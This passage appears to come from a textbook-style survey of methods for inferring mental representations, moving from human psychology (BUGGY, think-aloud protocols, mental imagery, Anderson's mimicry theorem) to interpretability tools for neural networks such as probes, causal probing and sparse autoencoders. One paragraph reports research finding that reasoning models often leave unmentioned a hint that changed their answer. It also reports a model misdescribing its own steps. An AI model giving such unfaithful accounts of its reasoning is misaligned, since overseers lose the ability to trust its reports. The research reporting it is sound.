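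Even with a powerful language, programs like BUGGY failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed, as Orey and Burton (1992) noted in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*. Some of these children may have been careless, and others may have switched faulty methods partway down the page. BUGGY worked best for children who followed a stable procedure and repeated the same mistake when the same situation came up.

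### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon had transcripts, or protocols, of subjects talking aloud as they worked, and analysed them line by line. In one of their puzzles, each letter stands for a different digit, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver is told at the start that D is 5. A student whose protocol they studied at length soon said that T must therefore be 0. He noticed that he was carrying a 1 into the next column, where L + L makes R, and concluded that R must be odd. His final answer alone would have shown almost nothing about how he reached it, but from such remarks Newell and Simon reconstructed the order in which he tried things and wrote a set of rules to reproduce it.

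People's accounts of their own minds can be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often draw on general ideas about what makes people do things, as an outside observer would.

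Anders Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that asking people afterwards why they chose the stockings produces the wrong kind of report, because it invites them to theorise. People who are asked to say what is passing through their mind as they work only have to put their current thoughts into words. Anders Ericsson and Simon expected these reports to be accurate, though incomplete, as long as the information was in the person's short-term memory at the time. A process that runs too fast or too automatically to leave anything in short-term memory will not appear in either kind of report.

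In Sternberg's experiment, subjects reported that they silently rehearsed the digits. The scan he inferred from their response times ran at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as anyone can say digits under their breath. Sternberg concluded that the rehearsal was real but was probably a separate process that kept the list in memory for the scan. If he was right, his subjects correctly reported the rehearsal but did not report the scan.

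Many recent language models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. This text closely resembles a verbal protocol, and some researchers treat it as one. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, discuss the proposal that the length of the text can stand in for human response time. Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) found some support for this: a reasoning model tended to write more on problems that took people longer. But as Shah and colleagues point out, such a match does not show that the model and the person used the same process.

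A model's written reasoning may not accurately describe its processing, and the evidence here resembles that from the stockings study. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may differ. Shah and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which researchers could read information about a model's answer from its activations before the model had written any reasoning. The explanation a model gives afterwards can also be wrong. For example, a Claude model described carrying the one when its internal steps were different.

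Unlike human speech, a model's written reasoning can take part in the computation, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next word. A researcher can cut the reasoning short, or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. This test can show that a model uses its text, but not that the text includes everything the model uses. For example, a model that multiplies two long numbers may need every intermediate product it writes down, yet never write out how it produced each one.

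### Are mental images pictures?

Psychologists used all of these kinds of evidence in a long dispute about mental images, which was over whether picture-like representations cause the experience of picturing things. Nearly everyone agrees that people have this experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes it from the representations that may or may not cause it.

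Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed people drawings of two objects made of cubes and asked whether they were the same shape. When the shapes matched, response time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four at 180. People seemed to rotate a mental image of one object at about 60 degrees a second until it matched the other. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues (1978) had people memorise a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. The subjects then closed their eyes, focused on one landmark and imagined a black speck moving to another. The time they took rose almost linearly with the distance between the landmarks, which ranged from 2 to 19 centimetres.

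Zenon Pylyshyn objected that these results don't require a mental picture. He proposed that people instead represent objects with propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as that the well lies north of the hut. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, so a proposition is not itself an English sentence. In *Representation of Knowledge*, Pylyshyn also complained that most theories of representation implicitly assume a small person in the head watching a screen. If a mental picture needs a viewer, a theory of imagery has to explain how that viewer sees.

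*The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) argues that the time people take to rotate a mental image does not favour pictures over propositions. Defenders of the picture theory had argued that if the mind stored a description of an object, a turn of 180 degrees should be easier than one of 45, because it only requires swapping "left" with "right" and "above" with "below". People actually take longer over 180 degrees. Anderson replied that a computer that stores an image as an array of points can compute a turn of 180 degrees in one step, with no more work than a turn of 10. To explain why people rotate images slowly and steadily, a picture theorist has to add the assumption that the mind moves in small steps. A propositional theorist can add the same assumption about a number that represents the object's angle.

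Anderson was equally critical of an argument for propositions, a position he had himself defended a few years earlier. Pylyshyn had argued that people must have an abstract code because they can put pictures into words and turn words into pictures, which requires a common format to connect the two. Anderson replied that if translating between two codes always required a third, translating between the first and the third would require a fourth, and so on without end.

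Pylyshyn's most useful contribution to the debate was a test of whether a process is cognitively penetrable, meaning that a change in what a person believes or wants changes the process in a way that makes sense given the new belief or aim. Your walking speed is penetrable, since you will hurry to a shop if you believe it is about to close, but the speed at which your pupils shrink in bright light is not. If scanning further across a mental image takes longer because images are laid out in a fixed medium, like a surface that the mind has to cross, then people's beliefs and aims should make little difference to the times. If it takes longer because people know that a real speck needs more time to cover more ground, and are acting this out, then a different task should remove the effect.

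Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon had people imagine a map on which a light went off at one place and immediately came on at another. Pylyshyn reported that people's response times then no longer depended on the distance between the two places. Other researchers described the island experiment to people who had not taken part, and these people could predict that response times would rise linearly with distance. That fits Pylyshyn's suspicion that the original subjects had been doing what they thought a person scanning a real map would do.

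Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker (1982) addressed this suspicion. They showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed at a place where a dot had been. The experimenters did not mention images or scanning, but response times still rose with the distance between the arrow and the dot. This is harder to explain as people acting out an instruction. The light experiment shows that people can shift their attention between places on an imagined map without crossing the space between them, while the arrow experiment suggests that they sometimes cross it because the task calls for it. Neither result settles what format the map is in.

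### Anderson's mimicry argument

Anderson offered a proof that, for a wide class of theories, we can't tell from behaviour alone which representation people use. He argued that nobody can test a representation without assuming something about the processes that act on it. Two theories with different representations can therefore make the same predictions if their processes differ in a way that compensates, which is known as mimicry.

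He divided a theory of the mind into four parts. There is a set of internal states. An encoding process $E$ turns a stimulus $S$ into one of these states. A process $T$ turns one state into the next, and a decoding process $D$ turns a state into a response. With two internal steps, for example, the response is

$$D(T(T(E(S))))$$

Now take a rival theory with different internal states. Suppose that a function $f$ pairs each state of the first theory with its own state in the second, so that no two share a partner. Suppose also that someone could compute $f$ and its inverse $f^{-1}$, which goes back the other way, and that both theories encode each stimulus as paired states. Anderson wrote this last condition as $E(S) = f^{-1}(E^*(S))$, with the star marking the rival theory, and said that such a rival preserves the "internal distinctions" of the first. We can then choose the rival's processes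 as follows:

$$E^*(S) = f(E(S)), \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

The small circle means "after", and one reads from right to left. The rival's process $T^*$ converts its state back into the first theory's format, applies $T$, and converts the result into its own format again. In a sequence of steps, each $f$ meets an $f^{-1}$ and the two cancel:

$$D^*(T^*(T^*(E^*(S)))) = D f^{-1}\, f T f^{-1}\, f T f^{-1}\, f E(S) = D(T(T(E(S))))$$

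For every stimulus, the rival theory predicts the same response as the first theory and involves the same number of steps. If we assume each step takes as long as the matching step in the first theory, the rival also predicts the same response times.

Anderson's worked example shows that the rival need not do all its real processing in the first theory's format, even though it seems to and so can look like a trick. In an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. A picture theory might represent the letter as a grid of ones and zeros. At each step, $T$ turns the grid by a small angle. Once the letter is upright, $D$ compares it with a stored grid and answers "yes" if enough squares match.

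Anderson's propositional rival describes an R by its six line segments, their lengths, the angles between them, and the angle at which the whole letter is tilted. According to the formula, $T^*$ should turn this description into a grid, rotate the grid, and describe the result. But only the tilt changes from one description to the next, so $T^*$ can change that one number by a small amount at each step, without ever making a grid. Anderson thought this model was, if anything, more plausible than the picture model it imitates.

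The binary and decimal pocket calculators that Marr contrasted are a simpler example of this. Here $f$ converts decimal numerals to binary, and nobody would build a binary calculator that converted every number back to decimal before adding. A theorem about neural networks now extends the argument by showing that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently unrestricted re-coding can match any network to any algorithm.

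Some of Anderson's colleagues thought that if two models go through matching steps, the difference between them is almost meaningless. He agreed, and suggested that psychologists stop trying to find the one true representation and look instead for a model that predicts what people do. He pointed out that this is hard enough, and that evidence against one model also counts against every equivalent model.

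### What might break the tie

Anderson thought that behaviour was not enough but that other evidence could help, and he looked first at the brain. If someone opened a skull and found a grid of activity in the shape of the object the person was imagining, he said, it would be unreasonable to go on doubting that mental images are pictures. The physiological evidence in 1978 was much less direct. Damage to the right side of the brain tends to harm spatial abilities more than verbal ones, and picture theorists cited this in their favour. Anderson replied that the right side might store propositions about visual things, or might hold the procedures for spatial tasks while the propositions were stored elsewhere.

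Later evidence came closer to his imagined grid. From the 1990s, Kosslyn and others reported activity during imagery in parts of the visual cortex laid out like the retina, so that neighbouring points in the visual field excite neighbouring patches of brain. Pylyshyn was not persuaded, because activity on a map-like surface does not show that later processes use its layout to read off distances and shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls the picture view "much disputed".

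Anderson also considered simplicity. If people store pictures and words in one abstract code, a single set of laws should govern memory for both. If experiments kept finding different laws for the two, a one-code theory could add a special assumption for each, but these would eventually become hard to believe. By contrast, his third criterion, efficiency, favoured several codes. The programming language Interlisp had lists for symbolic structures, arrays for things laid out in space, and strings for sequences. A programmer could put everything into lists, but the program would run much more slowly. By analogy, Anderson found it compelling that people should have three codes. The two criteria could at best show how many codes there are, and he doubted that they could show what any of them is like.

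In his reply, *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) argued that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He listed five mistakes in the argument, including the belief that an invertible function connects the matching states of rival theories. He also denied that propositional descriptions are especially economical, and that propositional models deserve as much credit as image models merely because they can account for the same data. He argued that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance, and that imagery seemed to be a case where they do.

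The objection about the invertible function is the most serious, because the whole proof depends on $f$. For example, many different pictures fit the proposition that a triangle is above a circle, because a picture also fixes the distance between the shapes. The right picture therefore cannot be recovered from the proposition, and someone who stored only the proposition could not tell an experimenter whether the gap was wider than the triangle. Theories that differ in what information is stored therefore make different predictions, whatever processes are added. Anderson's theorem is consistent with this, since his condition about internal distinctions excludes such pairs. He believed that a propositional theorist could always restore $f$ by listing the distances as well. That is true, but it changes the theory, so that the propositions now contain as much spatial detail as the picture.

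Anderson's assumption about time is also doubtful. Changing a tilt by a small amount could well be as quick as turning a grid, but for other pairs of theories, the conversion might take longer for a complicated shape than for a simple one, and the rival would then predict different response times. Anderson answered that we can always suppose the rival's hardware is faster, since nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. Pylyshyn wanted what he called strong equivalence, a match in the algorithm as well as in the outputs, so he thought psychologists had to find out about the mind's fixed machinery. He used cognitive penetrability to separate that machinery from what people know.

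Despite the theorem, behaviour can still help decide between some theories. The problem 52 − 38 distinguishes between two theories of how a child subtracts, and the light and arrow experiments challenge two theories of imagery. But no experiment of this kind can rule out a rival theory built to make the same predictions as the first in every case.

### The same methods on language models

Researchers without access to a language model's weights are in much the same position as the psychologists of the 1970s. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should favour words that are common in text, even where frequency is irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, they tested this on questions with exactly one right answer. When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30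 but only 17 per cent if it was 29, a number that people write less often. Ku and colleagues report a similar gap for messages in a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It did much better than GPT-4, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable, much as people take longer over harder problems. Today's models reason longer and can often write and run a program to do the counting, so GPT-4's scores are a poor guide to how often they fail.

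The older result is still a good example of what an error pattern can show. Counting letters one by one and writing down the result should be no harder for 29 letters than for 30, so GPT-4 was doing something else. It may have represented only a rough amount. If the list looked equally like 29 or 30, and 30 were ten times as common in text, weighing the evidence by how common each number is would favour 30 by ten to one. Or GPT-4 may have represented the count exactly but favoured the more common number in its last step, when choosing the word to write. The error would come from the representation in the first case and from a process in the second.

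Asking whether the number of letters is odd might help to separate the two accounts, because the model can answer without giving the number. A model with only a rough amount would have to guess, while a model with an exact count could answer correctly even if it then wrote "30". But as with the child's subtraction, a third account might fit both results. The model might work out oddness by pairing off the letters without counting them.

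Researchers have also borrowed visual search tasks from psychology. People can find a red shape among green ones almost at once, however many there are. A red square among red circles and green squares is much harder to find, because no single feature distinguishes it. Ku and colleagues describe a similar pattern in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models accurately find a target with a distinctive feature, but when the target is defined by a combination of features, their accuracy drops as the number of other objects grows. They also sometimes report a red circle in a picture that contains a red square and a blue circle, a mistake people also make when they see such a display briefly.

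Ku and colleagues explain these errors by interference. A system that represents colours and shapes separately can lose track of which colour goes with which shape when it handles several objects at once. If this is the cause, errors should increase when the objects share more features, and researchers have found that they do. This finding makes it less likely that the errors can be fully explained more simply, by crowded pictures being harder to see.

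Unlike Sternberg, researchers studying a transformer already know that it processes all parts of its input at once in each layer, because its designers built it that way. They therefore don't need to infer parallel processing from its errors, an inference that Townsend's result might seem to rule out. The errors are more informative about the representation than about whether the process is parallel. They suggest that the model stores "red" and "square" in a form that allows the two to be separated.

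Shah and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of judging a model by whether it matches people's average scores across a whole test. A model that matches them may still fail on the few items that psychologists designed to separate two theories, and those items matter more than the average. In the subtraction example, a program with the wrong bug could reproduce every answer a child gives on a page of problems like 253 − 118.

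When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its activations as well as devise better questions. For example, they can run the model on lists of 29 letters and check whether its activations encode an exact count that its answer does not show.

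## How do researchers find out what a network represents?

Suppose that a researcher runs a language model on lists of 29 and 30 letters and finds a pattern of activation that reliably differs between them. The pattern carries information about the count, but nothing else in the network may depend on it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

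- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In her hypothetical example, BERT, a Google language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to read parts of speech from BERT's activations. To test for use, the researcher removes some of the information about parts of speech from the activations, leaving the rest unchanged, and checks whether BERT's judgements get worse. To test whether BERT misrepresented "waltzes", the researcher shifts the activations towards "noun" and checks whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable.

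An intervention supports the hypothesis only if it makes the model's judgements worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. After "The man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an intervention removes the information about singular and plural, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent, its prediction may be worse, but the intervention has probably disturbed something other than number.

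Philosophers disagree about the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for a theory of belief. Most experiments on networks test only for information or use, so the dispute has had little effect on practice.

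### One unit at a time

"Grandmother cell" is neuroscientists' half-joking name for a neuron that would fire only at the sight of your grandmother. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues came close to finding one while recording from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. One neuron fired at pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all at pictures of other people. But the researchers could show only about a hundred pictures in a session, so they couldn't rule out that it responded to other people too, and it later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

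Researchers can show a network millions of pictures to see which ones a unit responds to. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found a unit that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". But many units respond to things that have nothing obvious in common, and researchers call these units polysemantic. Olah's group had described one unit in an image network, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

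A unit's responses are relevant only to the information criterion, and they can be a poor guide even to that. Many units may each respond slightly to a property even if none responds specifically to it, so a researcher who examines them one at a time could miss the property.

### Probing

A probe combines evidence from many units. For a property that is either present ($Z = 1$) or absent, a linear probe computes

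$$P(Z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, $w$ holds one weight per unit, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher trains $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, leaves the network itself alone, and tests the probe on new inputs. This is the network version of neural decoding.

The result has a precise meaning in information theory. The information that activations carry about a property is the amount by which knowing them reduces uncertainty about it:

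$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. The probe's average error on new inputs, measured in bits, can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. So if a probe's error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to a long philosophical tradition that explains representation by carried information, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, a successful probe would nearly settle whether a network represents something, but the view counts too much as representation. A network computes its activations $h$ from its input $s$, and no computation can add information about the input, so $I(Z; h)$ is never greater than $I(Z; s)$. By the same reasoning, the retina carries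 all the visual information that the brain has about a scene. A powerful enough decoder could find cats in the retina, or in the raw pixels of a photograph, but it would be odd to say that either represents cats.

Because later stages of processing can make information easier to extract, researchers usually restrict the probe, most often to linear functions. Harding gives a good reason for this. The probe stands in for the rest of the network, so it should extract information only in ways the rest of the network plausibly could.

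An unrestricted probe may also learn the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) devised control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the labels. The labels were not part of the language model's training, so a probe that scored well had memorised which word went with which label. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural network both identified real parts of speech about 97 per cent of the time. On the random labels, the linear probe scored about 71 per cent and the small neural network about 93. The small neural network's success with parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

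*Conditional probing* (2021) addresses the related problem that a word alone often reveals its part of speech. It measures how much better a probe performs with both the activations and a baseline, such as the word's initial vector, than with the baseline alone.

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a property such as tense was irrelevant, and probes could still read the property from the activations. This is unsurprising, because the word vectors carry many kinds of information when they enter the network, and training does not penalize the network for keeping information that does no harm.

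### Removing a property from the activations

In 1990, Daniel Salzman and colleagues changed neural activity instead of only decoding it. While monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, the researchers electrically stimulated neurons that responded most strongly to a particular direction. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction, which is good evidence that they used these neurons' activity to make the judgement. In causal probing, researchers do something similar to a network. They change its activations to alter what a probe reads from them, then see what happens to the output.

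Shaul Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a way to remove a property. They train a linear probe and delete the direction it relies on. If $w$ has length 1, the new activations are

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Because other directions may carry the same information, researchers train another probe on $h'$, delete its direction as well, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this method on BERT and compared the damage to its predictions with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

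A causal probe should remove all of the information about one property and leave the information about every other property intact, but these aims conflict. Suppose the network encodes number along one direction and animacy (whether a noun refers to something living) along another, 60 degrees away. Deleting the number direction leaves later layers with only $1 - \cos^2 60° = 0.75$ of their usual signal along the animacy direction. If the output then gets worse, the cause could be either the lost number information or the weakened animacy signal. Deleting only part of the number information would preserve more of the animacy signal, but the network might still use the part that remained.

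Marc Canby and colleagues (2024) measured several causal probing methods and found this trade-off in all of them. Harding defines the ideal intervention as one that reduces the information available to every plausible probe for the target, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. She accepts that real experiments only approximate this. In her example, a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher removes the information about number, and the model can then no longer choose between "waves" and "wave". This seems to confirm that the model used number, but the intervention may also have disrupted its analysis of which words belong together.

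Researchers can partly guard against this by training many probes for other properties, which takes little compute, and by testing sentences in which the properties vary independently. If two properties can't be separated even then, Harding suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about which one the network represents. This troubles her less than it might have troubled a psychologist of the 1970s, because an experiment can satisfy her criteria to different degrees.

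### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Unlike probing and causal probing, representational similarity analysis does not require the researcher to name a property in advance. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced the method in neuroscience in 2008. The researcher presents a set of stimuli, records the activity pattern for each, and calculates the distance between every pair of patterns. With 92 pictures, there are 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 pairs. The researcher then repeats the procedure on a second system and correlates the two lists of distances.

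Researchers can compare a monkey's brain with a human's, or a human brain with a network, without deciding which unit in one corresponds to which in the other. In 2008, Kriegeskorte's group reported that activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, separated living from non-living things in both monkeys and people.

The analysis shows which stimuli a system represents similarly, but not which features make them similar or whether later processing uses the similarity. It also can't detect differences in coding that preserve the distances between activity patterns. For example, rotating all of a network's activations in the same way would change how each unit responds but leave every distance the same. This is useful for comparing brains, whose neurons never match one to one, but it also means that matching distances don't show how each system uses its activity.

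### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) suggested that polysemantic units can result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but a small network they trained sometimes fitted five features into two units by spacing the directions evenly, like the corners of a regular pentagon.

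Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72° = 0.31 instead of 0. A threshold of 0.4 removes this false signal. If two non-neighbouring features are active together, the reading for each falls to 1 + cos 144° = 0.19, while the reading for the inactive feature between them rises to 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The threshold then removes both active features and keeps the inactive one. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning few of them are active at once.

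If this is how networks store features, then a researcher who knew the directions could take an activation vector apart. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from data. It turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and together these columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

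$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the right-hand term penalises using many features. Increasing $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions and a worse reconstruction.

The idea of sparse coding comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of nature photographs from a few elements at a time. The elements it learned resembled short edges at various angles, much like the patterns that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. This suggested that the visual cortex might also use a sparse code.

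In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model. One feature responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the model's behaviour, but a value so far outside the normal range provides only weak evidence about how the model uses the feature in ordinary text.

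The loss function does not depend on what features mean, so someone has to label each one. Researchers usually read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common, or have a language model do this. The label may not fit weaker activations, which are far more common. A feature can also fail to activate when its label applies. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) found one that seemed to mark words beginning with S but did not respond to "short", because a separate feature for "short" activated instead. Researchers therefore need to look for such cases when they test a label.

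Several results in 2025 damaged confidence in sparse autoencoders. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two on the same data from a Llama model, with different random starting weights, and found that they shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, and many of the resulting features scored about as high on an automated measure of interpretability as features from trained networks. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features did, and the team moved most of its effort to other work.

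Kenny Peng and colleagues replied later that year that these tests had mostly used sparse autoencoders to find concepts the researchers already had in mind. A probe trained on examples of harmful requests has an obvious advantage at detecting harmful requests. They argued that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. They seem right about what the method is for, but its discoveries still need testing by other means. Google DeepMind itself released a large new set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

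Researchers at Anthropic also still use dictionary features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used them in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to check results from a different method. They note that dictionaries take a lot of computation to train and that researchers must then interpret each feature, whereas a linear probe takes little computation but measures only the concept a researcher chose.

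### Are features directions?

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both depend on some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode properties as directions or linear subspaces of activation space. The hypothesis has some theoretical appeal because every unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use a property that lies along a direction. Early evidence came from word vectors in 2013, when taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen".

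One of the best-known tests uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the transformer's activations. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2 per cent wrong. The transformer therefore seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

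In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the earlier probes had used the wrong labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and linear probes then became almost perfect. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and no linear function of the two facts can combine them in this way. When Nanda's group changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by pushing the activations along a direction, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. These results are good evidence of use. (Whether the network computes the board by general rules is a separate dispute.)

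Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found an exception in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector. They trained networks to store a sequence and then repeat it. Larger networks gave different positions in the sequence different subspaces, but the smallest ones used different magnitudes along the same directions. The researchers called these onion representations because the network has to peel away one layer to read the next. Similarly, if the digits 3 and 7 are stored in the single number 3.7, one can read the 3 first and then subtract it to isolate the 7.

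Large language models also have features that need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that some models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Moving the activations around a circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle lies in a plane, so this is evidence against the narrow claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against the broader claim about subspaces. The broader claim needs a limit on the size of the subspace, because the hypothesis would exclude nothing if the subspace could be as large as the whole layer.

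### Some features are much louder than others

Even if two features are linear where the network reads them, common methods may find one and miss the other. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains for neuroscientists work from 2024 in which researchers trained a small network on lists of binary digits. The network had to report two yes-or-no features of each list. The easy feature was a linear function of the digits, and the hard one was highly non-linear. The network learned both and made no errors on new lists.

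The researchers then examined the last layer before the output. The network classified the activations from this layer linearly for each feature, so it used both features in the same way, and it did so equally reliably. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. Most individual units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one.

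For example, suppose that the easy feature moves the activations 3 units either way along one direction, while the hard feature moves them 1 unit either way along another. Their variances are 9 and 1. The output layer can use both equally well by giving the hard feature's direction a weight three times as large. A researcher who measures importance by variance will think that the easy feature matters nine times as much.

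Principal component analysis is especially vulnerable because it finds the directions in which the data vary most. In this network, the leading components separated the inputs cleanly by the easy feature and showed little trace of the hard one. Researchers often plot these components, and here they would see two tidy clusters and might not look for the hard feature.

Similarity analysis has the same weakness. In the example above, two inputs that differ only in the hard feature are 2 units apart, and two that differ only in the easy one are 6 apart. Inputs that differ in both are $\sqrt{6^2 + 2^2} \approx 6.3$ apart, so the hard feature adds little to the distance. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard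 feature did not look particularly similar to each other either.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that there are more ways to represent a non-linear feature. For example, to represent whether exactly one of two digits is 1, one network might have a unit for "the first but not the second" and a unit for "the second but not the first". Another might have units for "at least one" and "both", and subtract the second unit from the first. The first network's units do not distinguish 00 from 11, and the second's do not distinguish 01 from 10, so neither set of activations can be fully recovered from the other.

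This matters for comparisons between networks and brains. Neuroscientists often judge a model by comparing how well it predicts one person's brain activity with how well another person's brain activity does. They treat the second figure as a ceiling and the remaining variation as noise. But some of that variation may come from a hard computation that both people perform but represent differently. A model could then reach the ceiling without performing that computation.

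The researchers found similar biases in transformers and in image networks. They accept that "bias" may be the wrong word for the representations themselves, which reflect real differences between the features, but they maintain that the conclusions people draw from them are biased. Ignoring variance would not help, because most low-variance directions in a network are noise.

Causal experiments don't fully solve the problem either. Researchers usually test directions they have already found by looking at the activations, so a feature missed at that stage never gets tested. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible. In their small network, someone who deleted the easy direction would notice that half of the output still worked, and would know to keep looking. Such a gap is much harder to notice in a language model that can do thousands of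 things.

Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Consider a toy version that adds 37 and 25, using numbers that wrap around from 99 to 0. The owner encrypts each number by adding a secret random key, 81 to the first and 46 to the second, which gives 18 and 71. Someone without the keys can add these to get 89. The owner then subtracts both keys and gets 62. Real schemes can perform any calculation, not just addition.

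Neither the 18 nor the 71 resembles the number it stands for. A system that worked this way throughout could add perfectly, yet no ordinary probe would find a digit or a carry inside it. Such a system is close to the rival theory in Anderson's mimicry argument, with encryption as the function that re-codes each state.

No one suggests that networks learn to encrypt their activations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, and that the need for efficiency may also push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. If so, linear probes work because of practical facts about learning and computation, and researchers can't assume they will work in a new kind of network.

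### A global workspace in a language model

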